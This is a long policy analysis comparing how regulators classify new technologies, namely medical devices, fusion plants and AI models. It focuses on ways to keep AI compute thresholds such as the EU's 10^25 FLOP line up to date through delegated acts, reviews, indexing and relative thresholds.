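Critics also worry about how later devices enter an existing class. In a 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its device resembles a predicate, which usually takes less clinical evidence than showing that the device works. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process was, with some exceptions, not designed to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that the FDA should replace it. Its criticism was strongest for predicates that were on sale before Congress reformed device law in 1976, many of which nobody had ever assessed. The criticism is weaker for De Novo classes, because each starts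 from a device that the FDA has examined.

Small differences can add up. Suppose the first device in a class detects 90 per cent of cases, and reviewers accept each successor that is no more than two percentage points worse than its own predicate. The fifth successor could then detect only 80 per cent, although every comparison looked reasonable. The FDA can prevent this by setting a minimum level of performance in the special controls, so that every product has to meet the same standard whichever predicate its maker chooses.

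### Is a fusion plant a nuclear reactor?

Today's nuclear power stations release energy by splitting heavy atoms, a process called fission, while a fusion plant would release it by joining light ones. Both involve radioactive material, so a regulator who relied on the word "nuclear" would put them in the same class.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) claimed authority over commercial fusion in 2009 but told its staff to wait until commercial use became more predictable before spending much effort on rules. It returned to the question in 2020, after Congress ordered it to prepare rules for advanced reactors, including fusion, by the end of 2027. In January 2023 the staff set out three options. The NRC could treat fusion plants like fission reactors. It could apply its rules for "byproduct material", which cover radioactive substances in places such as hospitals, factories and laboratories.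 Or it could start with the byproduct rules and later write criteria for moving the most hazardous designs into the reactor class.

The staff recommended the hybrid option, according to the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group. The NRC's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had also favoured a hybrid in its 2022 *Draft SECY White Paper on Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems*. On 13 April 2023, the commissioners chose the byproduct rules instead. In *Staff Requirements* (2023), they told the staff to alert them if a future design presented hazards "sufficiently beyond" those of the machines then in development.

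The NRC's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), the proposed rule that followed, explains the choice by comparing how the two kinds of plant fail. Operators of a fission reactor have to act to stop the reaction, and the fuel then gives off enough heat that the reactor needs emergency cooling. Fusion fuel reacts only while equipment keeps it at the right temperature and density. If the equipment fails, the reaction stops by itself, and the NRC does not expect the remaining heat to require an emergency cooling system.

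Many fusion designs burn tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the reaction produces neutrons that make the machine's parts radioactive. Operators therefore need to contain radioactive material, shield people from radiation and keep track of the tritium. The NRC already asks this of its byproduct licensees, who range from users of portable gauges to operators of large industrial irradiators. American developers have told the NRC that they expect to hold about 5 to 10 million curies of tritium on a site, or roughly half a kilogram to a kilogram, though these are estimates for plants that do not exist yet. ITER, the international fusion experiment in France, may hold up to four kilograms.

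The NRC describes its rule as covering "near-term" machines, which it defines by physical features instead of dates. These machines contain no material that can sustain a fission chain reaction, need engineered systems to keep their reaction going, stop without intervention when something goes wrong, and need no active cooling afterwards. A credible accident should give someone outside the site only a low dose, such as less than 1 rem, which is about as much as a CT scan of the abdomen. The reasoning behind the class would not apply to a machine without these features.

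### Where the fusion rules stand, and who objects

Congress endorsed the NRC's choice in July 2024, in a law that treats fusion machines as a kind of particle accelerator. The NRC published its proposed rule on 26 February 2026 and took comments until 27 May. Its staff have told Congress that they are on track to issue final rules by December 2027. National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) reports that Tennessee's own fusion rules took effect on 9 June, before the federal rules were final. Under agreements with the NRC, 40 states oversee about 90 per cent of the country's licensed nuclear materials, so state officials will handle most fusion applications. These officials have regulated laboratory fusion machines for more than 25 years.

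Two months before the commissioners voted, members of Congress in the Fusion Caucus (2023) wrote to the NRC about fusion's safety advantages, including the impossibility of a meltdown. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New NRC Draft Rule for Licensing Fusion Reactors Fails to Address Serious* (2024), physicist Edwin Lyman argues that regulators need to evaluate fusion plants thoroughly from design through construction and operation. The group says the commissioners voted under pressure from the fusion industry, and it objects that the byproduct rules cover the radioactive material but not the safety of the plant's operations. Two NRC staff members also dissented from the draft rule because fusion power plants, which would be far more powerful and run much hotter than particle accelerators, could have hazards and waste "significantly beyond" theirs.

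The NRC responds that it can demand more information from any applicant and attach whatever conditions a particular machine needs. It would also require applicants to determine whether an accident could give someone off-site more than 1 rem and, if so, to write an emergency plan for the surrounding area. These powers address much of the objection if officials use them. But the NRC includes a low accident dose in its description of a near-term machine, so its choice of class assumes something that only a review of each design can confirm.

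The Breakthrough Institute's *The Fusion Framework* calls the lighter byproduct rules a proportionate choice, but objects to accounting for tritium with fixed inventory thresholds. The amount on site keeps changing because a fusion plant breeds, burns and recirculates tritium, and loses some into its own structure. The institute also thinks that even a low-risk plant should have a simple emergency plan, and that the rule should include more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

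### Britain's version

In June 2022, after a public consultation, the British government decided that the Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplaces in general, and the environment agencies would continue to regulate fusion plants. The government's *Draft National Policy Statement for fusion energy generation (EN-8)* (2026) gives fusion's hazard profile as the reason. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which supervises fission power stations, has a smaller role, such as overseeing the transport of radioactive material.

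The June 2026 draft deals with planning permission. In England, a fusion plant above 50 MW needs consent from the national government, and ministers want to count heat as well as electricity towards that figure so that a large plant selling only heat could not avoid this requirement. Developers of smaller demonstration plants can ask to opt in to the national process, as data centre developers can. The draft names no approved sites, and the UK government has ruled out limits on local population density because it considers the radiological risk low. A plant that combines fusion with fission falls under the separate policy for fission. The consultation closed on 17 August, and the government plans to bring the final statement into force in spring 2027.

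Officials examining a planning application will have to assume that the safety regulators do their job properly. Residents who think the government chose the wrong regulators in 2022 will therefore have little chance to contest that choice when a developer proposes a plant near them.

A British rule on radiation works much like the American default for devices. Nobody may adopt a new type of practice that exposes people to ionising radiation until the government has found that its benefits justify the harm to health. In December 2025 the company developing Britain's prototype fusion plant applied for such a finding on behalf of all fusion developers, so the others should be able to rely on the result.

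### Four ways in which the cases differ

| | New medical device, US | Fusion plant, US | Fusion plant, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for the unclassified | Strictest class, so no sale | Federal rules deferred, with states licensing small machines | Existing safety regulators, but no new radiation practice without a decision |
| Who asks for a class | The manufacturer | Congress and the NRC, under industry pressure according to critics | Ministers, and one developer for the radiation decision |
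| What evidence decides | Tests of the actual device | Physics and estimates for unbuilt plants | Expected hazards and a public consultation |
| Does the decision set a precedent? | Yes, a published class that rivals can join | Yes, for all machines with the listed features | Yes, for all designs that do not involve fission |

The strict default makes device companies produce evidence that the FDA would struggle to gather itself. It also limits the damage from a mistake, because the agency examines at least one real product before opening a class to others. A government that classifies a whole technology in advance gives developers certainty sooner, but a wrong assumption affects every plant. The NRC's list of physical features and its instruction to report unusual designs are therefore important parts of the decision.

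Mississippi's treatment of xAI's trailer-mounted turbines had little in common with either approach. The company asked for a classification, as a device maker would, but the regulator answered in four days, without public comment or tests of the combined emissions of dozens of turbines.

### What carries over to AI

The reasoning used for fusion suits AI facilities fairly well. Officials asked how a plant could hurt people, then chose rules with controls for those hazards. Planners can do the same for a data centre by looking at its noise, exhaust and electricity demand, without deciding whether it counts as "storage". An English council that judges a data centre as *sui generis* already looks at these effects, but its decision does not create a class for the next council to use. Other councils did follow the Magna Park appeal of 2009, rather like a predicate, but they adopted only its label,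 which came with no special controls on power or cooling.

The EU allows any AI use that is neither banned nor listed as high-risk, which is the opposite of the FDA's default, so a text-based companion chatbot needs little more than a notice. Reversing the EU's default for all software would be unworkable. The FDA's strict default applies only to medical devices, and the agency received fewer than 100 De Novo requests a year. A regulator that had to clear all new software, including every spam filter, would soon have a long backlog. A strict default could work for a similarly narrow category, such as companion apps aimed at children.

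The EU's rule for the largest models is closer to De Novo. A provider whose model starts in the top class can submit evidence that the model does not belong there. But if the provider succeeds, only that model leaves the class. The next provider with a similar model has to make its own case, whereas a device maker could point to the earlier decision.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* discusses approvals for AI models similar to those for nuclear reactors, the strictest nuclear regime. The fusion decision shows that nuclear regulators do not apply that regime to everything nuclear. They could justify lighter rules for fusion because physics limits what can go wrong and an applicant can calculate the radiation dose at the site boundary. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for a general-purpose model, whose abilities may improve when an operator runs it for longer or gives it new tools.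 Unlike a fusion plant, which stays at one site, a published model can also be copied in minutes.

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined the medical comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) and found that approval before release would fit the most advanced models badly in several ways. Regulators would struggle to define the product, and they could not put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, which might also spread from one system or user to others. Many organisations also share in building and using a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a related point when they compare AI developers with banks instead of drug makers. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for good, and they think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of the obstacles.

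Their objections are much weaker against AI with one defined job. A program that ranks job applicants has an intended use, a provider and a set of errors that testers can measure, much like Caption Guidance. The EU AI Act already has a rule similar to the FDA's change plans for such systems. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that its provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment. The provider of a general office agent could not easily write such a plan, because it would have to list in advance what its customers will ask the agent to do.

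## How can classes and thresholds be kept up to date?

Legislators can write into a statute who may change a class later and on what grounds, much as a maker of AI medical software can agree with the FDA in advance how it will change its product. If they leave this out, officials can only stretch the old wording or ask for a new law. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for AI models is the best test of this approach so far, because the European Commission has had the power to change it since August 2024.

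### The power to move the 10^25 line

The European Commission must use a delegated act to change the threshold. Such an act can amend non-essential parts of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts a text and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council. They cannot rewrite the text, but either can block it within three months, or within six if one of them asks for more time. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law.

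The European Commission's *Article 51* page states that the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's *Recital 111* adds that the threshold should change over time and that the EU's AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons call updating the threshold a statutory duty. But the article sets no date for a change, and somebody has to judge when one is necessary.

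In January 2025, the French government wanted an urgent review of the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold and a new figure by August, when the duties for model providers would begin, according to the regulatory news service MLex. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called for 10^26 FLOP by the same date, arguing that 10^25 risked catching less capable models than lawmakers had intended. By July, Germany was also pushing for a higher threshold, and both governments wanted to ease the burden on their own firms. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who often warns about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision.

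The Commission promised to brief governments that September. In February 2026, its internal list of priorities showed a delegated act on the threshold as "tentatively scheduled for 2026", according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), a law firm's bulletin. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to any update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The amendment of July 2026 did not change the threshold, and it was still in place when the Commission's power to fine providers began in August. No delegated act on it appears to have followed.

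### Up or down?

People who agree that a compute threshold is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that better training methods have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. After three years, or four doublings, a developer would need only a sixteenth as much compute to reach the same ability. A threshold meant to catch every model as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model of 2023 should therefore have fallen to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by 2026.

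Meanwhile, the compute used to train leading models has grown at least fourfold a year. A threshold meant to catch only models near the frontier should therefore have risen 64-fold over the same three years, to 6.4 × 10^26. The two updated thresholds differ by a factor of about 1,000, so regulators need to decide what the threshold is for before they can update it.

The higher figure fits the Act better, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But with the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as in the German submission, the presumption would probably not have covered GPT-5, and the Commission would have had to designate it individually.

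Others would rather rely less on compute. The German government wants the classification to be based on more than computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, warns that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The Commission could partly reduce the reliance on compute through a delegated act, since Article 51 also allows it to supplement benchmarks and indicators. Dropping compute altogether would probably need a new law.

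An EU government can sue the Commission for failing to act. EU law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insecticides, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 setting criteria for which substances disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. Sweden could rely on a fixed deadline, but a government suing over the 10^25 threshold would have to argue that an update was "necessary".

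### Adding a high-risk use

The other main part of the Act that the European Commission can change itself is the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which it says it must review every year. It can add a use only if the use falls within one of the eight areas already in the annex and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already there. It can also delete a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that this does not lower the overall level of protection.

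Schools might start using AI to decide which pupils to refer to a counsellor. Education is one of the eight areas, so if the annex does not already cover this use, the Commission could add it by delegated act once it had evidence of the risk. Companionship is not one of the eight areas, so making companion chatbots a high-risk class of their own would probably need an amendment by Parliament and the Council. The Commission does not have to report on whether the annex needs new areas until August 2028. Simmons & Simmons describe a US bill that would create a class for companion chatbots, defined by their "primary purpose", and require operators to verify users' ages.

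### California's yearly review

A review clause requires someone to review a rule at set intervals. Oro Valley's planning commission, for example, wants its council to do this every two years. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those definitions contain the 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue thresholds.

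The statute also requires the department to consider how early a developer can work out whether the law covers it, how complicated that is, and whether an outsider could check the answer. The department must hear from academics, companies and open-source developers, and take account of thresholds in federal law and international standards. Because the review covers whole definitions, the department could recommend replacing compute with another measure. Bommasani and colleagues had urged policymakers to allow for this, since changing the number does not help if the measure itself no longer works.

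Under SB 53, the department can only recommend a new compute threshold, whereas SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set it from 2027. The legislature has to pass an amendment to change the threshold, and ordinary California statutes take effect the following January, so a recommendation made this winter would normally change nothing before 2028. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, leading models will use four times as much by then. New York's law also sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, so if only California changed its threshold, developers would have to follow two different ones.

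### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody acts to keep it. Moratoriums on data centres work this way. The one-year pause in Zephyrhills expires in June 2027, and the city will return to its old categories if it has not written new ones by then.

Texas has set expiry dates for most of its agencies since 1977. An agency closes on its date unless the legislature renews it, usually for twelve years. Before that date, a commission made up mainly of legislators reviews the agency's work. This process covers the utility regulator that applies the state's 75 MW rule for large loads.

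Setting a rule to expire unless it is renewed works best when everyone would notice the rule's absence. If a useful safety rule lapses because a legislature is busy or deadlocked, people lose its protection without anyone having argued for ending it. Drafters can avoid this by making renewal automatic, but that removes most of the pressure to reconsider the rule. For example, the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under the AI Act lasts five years, until August 2029, and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

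### Guidelines and individual decisions

Guidelines let a regulator explain how it interprets a class without changing the law, and they can be revised quickly. In 2025 the Commission raised its indicative threshold for general-purpose models tenfold within about three months of publishing its draft. But guidelines can also be late. The Commission missed its February 2026 statutory deadline for guidance on high-risk systems and did not publish even a draft until May.

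The July 2026 amendment relies more heavily on guidelines. According to Mondaq, the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for how providers monitor high-risk systems after sale, and will issue guidance by September 2027 instead. A provider can disagree with guidance and argue its case in court, so guidelines are a poor way to settle questions that companies have strong reasons to contest.

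Regulators can designate individual models that a general threshold misses. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission can also update the criteria for these designations by delegated act. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the Commission had postponed work on the criteria, among other tasks. If it raises the threshold before finishing that work, it will rely more on designation while the criteria are still vague.

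EU competition officials have already used a similar power. The Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeeper" platforms, normally those with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, had too few monthly users to meet the first threshold. The Commission opened an investigation in September 2023, found that iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, and designated it in April 2024. Eight months is quick by the standards of EU lawmaking, but the investigation covered one product from a company the Commission already knew well. An office doing this for twenty models a year would need a lot of staff.

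### Indexing

Automatic indexing ties a threshold to a published statistic, so the threshold changes without a new decision. American companies must notify the government of mergers above a certain value, which Congress set at $50 million in 2000. Since 2005 the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted that value each year in line with the size of the economy, and by 2025 it had reached $126.4 million. Congress did not index the $500,000 revenue threshold it set in federal wage law in 1989. Prices have more than doubled since then, so the threshold now covers businesses that would once have been too small.

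Indexing works for monetary thresholds because a statistical office publishes the figures and has no stake in who crosses the threshold. No comparable series exists for training compute. Analysts estimate it from benchmark scores and developers' scattered disclosures, and an index built on those estimates would carry their errors into the law. A legislature could instead fix the growth rate in advance, for instance by multiplying the threshold by four every January. Developers would then know future thresholds, but the threshold would rise too fast if growth in training compute slowed. People would also still disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall, because an index based on better training methods would lower it, while one based on larger training runs would raise it.

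### A tenth of the largest training run

A relative threshold changes with the technology it applies to. An American export rule of January 2025 was partly relative. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but exempted any that were less powerful than the best model whose weights anyone could download. Officials never enforced the rule, so the exemption was never tested in practice.

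A purer version is the moving threshold that Kumar and Manning tested, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In an invented example, five developers, A to E, each release one model a year. The largest model in the first year is trained with 10^27 FLOP, and every developer's training compute grows fourfold each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
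| Developer A | 1 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| Developer B | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^27 |
| Developer C | 1.5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| Developer D | 6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 9.6 × 10^26 |
| Developer E | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| **A tenth of the largest run** | 1 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| New models above that line | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New models above a fixed 10^26 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
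| New models above a fixed 10^25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The relative threshold covers A, B and C every year, while a fixed threshold of 10^26 covers everyone by year 3. In practice, the number covered by the relative threshold would be less steady, since Kumar and Manning's forecast ranges from 6 to 35 models a year.

Developer D has the hardest time planning because its legal duties depend on when A finishes its next model. At the start of year 2, the largest run so far is A's 10^27, so the threshold is 10^26 and D's planned model, at 2.4 × 10^26, is above it. D hires evaluators and prepares its safety documents. If A finishes its next model in June, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26 and D, releasing in September, is no longer covered. If A's training run slips to December, D is still covered when it releases.

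D may not know where the line is, because it can only estimate A's training compute. If its estimate is off by a factor of 2.2, the average error for Epoch AI's benchmark method, D could place the year 1 line anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^26. C and D both fall inside that range. With a fixed line, a developer can work out whether its model will cross the line while it is planning the run.

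The regulator also has to decide how to treat older models. C's model from year 1 is above the line when it comes out and well below it a year later. If duties end at that point, C can stop assessing a model that is no less capable and may have more users than ever. If duties continue, the number of supervised models grows by three every year, and the regulator's workload is no longer steady.

Advance notice would remove most of the uncertainty. Japan's Top Runner programme has set relative standards for the energy efficiency of appliances and cars since the late 1990s. Officials turn the performance of the best product on the market into a fixed target and give manufacturers several years to reach it. A regulator of AI models could likewise announce each January a threshold equal to a tenth of the compute used in the previous year's largest run. In the example, the threshold would be 2.5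 × 10^25 in year 1 if A's previous model had used a quarter as much compute, then 10^26 in year 2 and 4 × 10^26 in year 3. It would cover four models a year instead of three, and developers would know before starting a run that year whether it would be covered.

The EU could calculate such a line because providers in its top class already report their compute to the Commission. Publishing the line would reveal roughly how large the biggest run was, since anyone could multiply by ten, but officials could round the figure. A relative line would still miss E's models even after they became able to help someone make a weapon, because E's models would stay below it as long as A's kept growing.

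### How long updates have taken

Dated steps show how long governments have needed to make or change these classes, and which part of the process took longest.

| Rule | Steps | Total | Longest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in England's national planning regime | Consultation July 2024, decision December 2024, regulations laid October 2025 and dated January 2026, draft policy October 2026 | 27 months, unfinished | Turning the decision into regulations, about 10 months |
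| US federal rules for large loads | Conference November 2024, Energy Secretary's request October 2025, orders June 2026 | About 20 months | Before the request, nearly 12 months |
| The AI Act's high-risk duties | Proposal April 2021, law in force August 2024, listed uses covered from December 2027 | 79 months | From law to duties, 40 months |
| Amendment of the AI Act | Proposal November 2025, Parliament's vote June 2026, in force July 2026 | 8 months | From proposal to vote, 7 months |

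In England, the longest delay came after ministers had decided what to do. They took under five months to consult and decide, then about ten to lay an amendment that in substance added data centres to a list. The draft policy took nearly as long again. On Epoch AI's growth estimate, the capacity of the largest AI site grew more than sixfold during those 27 months. That total excludes the earlier period of inaction after ministers left data centres off the first list of eligible business projects in 2013.

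English ministers can be much quicker. In July 2020 they made regulations merging shops, offices and several other uses into the new Class E, which took effect six weeks later. A campaign group challenged the regulations in court and lost. The government could amend the Use Classes Order for data centres in the same way, so the delay is a choice.

The federal energy regulator, FERC, issued its orders about eight months after the Energy Secretary's request, although the Secretary had asked for a decision by the end of April. Almost a year had already passed between FERC's November 2024 conference on large customers that build next to power stations and that formal request. Texas passed its law in a single session in 2025, but its legislature normally meets for only 140 days every two years, so a bill that fails in May may have to wait until the January after next.

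The AI Act took 39 months to make, and its high-risk duties will take another 40 to come into force. The second period would have been 24 months, but the duties were postponed in July 2026 because standards were late and national authorities were slow. Earlier work on the standards might have helped with these problems, but faster lawmaking would not have.

Three EU institutions negotiated the amendment to the AI Act in eight months, with a full vote on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU. The delegated act on the 10^25 threshold needs no such negotiation, but it has not appeared in the 22 months since France asked for it. The negotiators had a deadline, because high-risk duties for listed uses would otherwise have begun on 2 August. By contrast, the Commission faces no particular consequence if it leaves the 10^25 threshold alone for another year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission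 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that where a law does not set a date, the Commission can decide when to act. A statutory deadline would probably speed up updates more than a simpler procedure would, although the Swedish case shows that the Commission can miss deadlines too.

### Certainty

Companies and governments often prefer a known date to an uncertain one, even when the uncertain one would be better. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a final date as a backstop. It defended this "flexible mechanism" to member states in slides included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). Several governments called it a source of legal uncertainty, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to Omnibus on AI*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries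 edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines* that by January 2026 governments were moving towards fixed dates and had removed the Commission's power to start the duties early. The final law has fixed dates.

That preference is reasonable for start dates, since a company needs to know when to have its documents ready. It is weaker for thresholds that rise. A provider that has prepared for the top class loses some money if the threshold moves above it, but it can't be fined for having prepared too much. Lowering a threshold, however, brings in developers who had planned on staying below it. A regulator could therefore raise thresholds at short notice and lower them only after a year or so of warning. A sudden rise would hurt the people the duties protected, so they would need a chance to object too.

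### What courts will allow

Courts limit how far officials can update a class on their own. EU law reserves the essential elements of an act for the legislature, and *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU's technology commissioner, cites a series of court decisions confirming this. Officials can change the 10^25 figure because the Act expressly allows it, but they would risk exceeding their powers if they used a delegated act to create a class for AI agents with its own duties.

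American courts have become stricter about agencies reinterpreting old statutes. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. An agency that fits turbines or data centres into an old definition therefore runs a greater risk of losing in court years later, after companies have relied on its reading. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Court also required clear authority from Congress for rules of great economic and political importance.

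Legislatures can keep thresholds current by explicitly giving agencies the power to change them. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute can still give an agency discretion, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a broad delegation to the Federal Communications Commission because Congress had set adequate limits on it. Texas has done this on a small scale by letting its utility regulator lower the 75 MW threshold if necessary. Courts have much less reason to strike down a change when the statute specifies the original threshold, who may change it and on what grounds.

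### Lobbying

Each review gives the affected companies another chance to weaken a rule, and they usually have more representatives there than the public does. The submission in the German lobby register asked the Commission to raise the threshold and to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. The second change would have moved some models out of the top class even if the threshold had stayed the same.

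The amendment of the AI Act worried campaigners for the same reason. In April 2026, 41 organisations and experts asked the EU institutions to reject it. The *Open Letter* (2026) from EDRi, a European digital rights network, objected that the proposal went far beyond the "technical changes" it was meant to make. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive but argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

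Lobbyists can exploit a narrow review less easily than a review of a whole statute, because they have less to bargain over if officials can change only one number, on listed grounds and with published evidence. California's statute partly narrows its review by fixing the questions its department must answer. However, a very narrow review may leave officials adjusting a measure that they ought to replace.

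### Staff

Updating classes takes resources that regulators also need for enforcement. The Commission's 2026 list put enforcement procedures first and postponed both the designation criteria and a method for measuring the energy used in training. By August 2027, the Commission must also adopt delegated acts on how the AI Act overlaps with product law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

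An out-of-date threshold worsens the staff shortage, since officials have to read notifications and reports for every model above it. Raising the 10^25 threshold would free some of the staff needed to find dangerous models below it. But the same officials would first have to draft the delegated act, consult on it and defend it, which may be why an overloaded office keeps putting it off.
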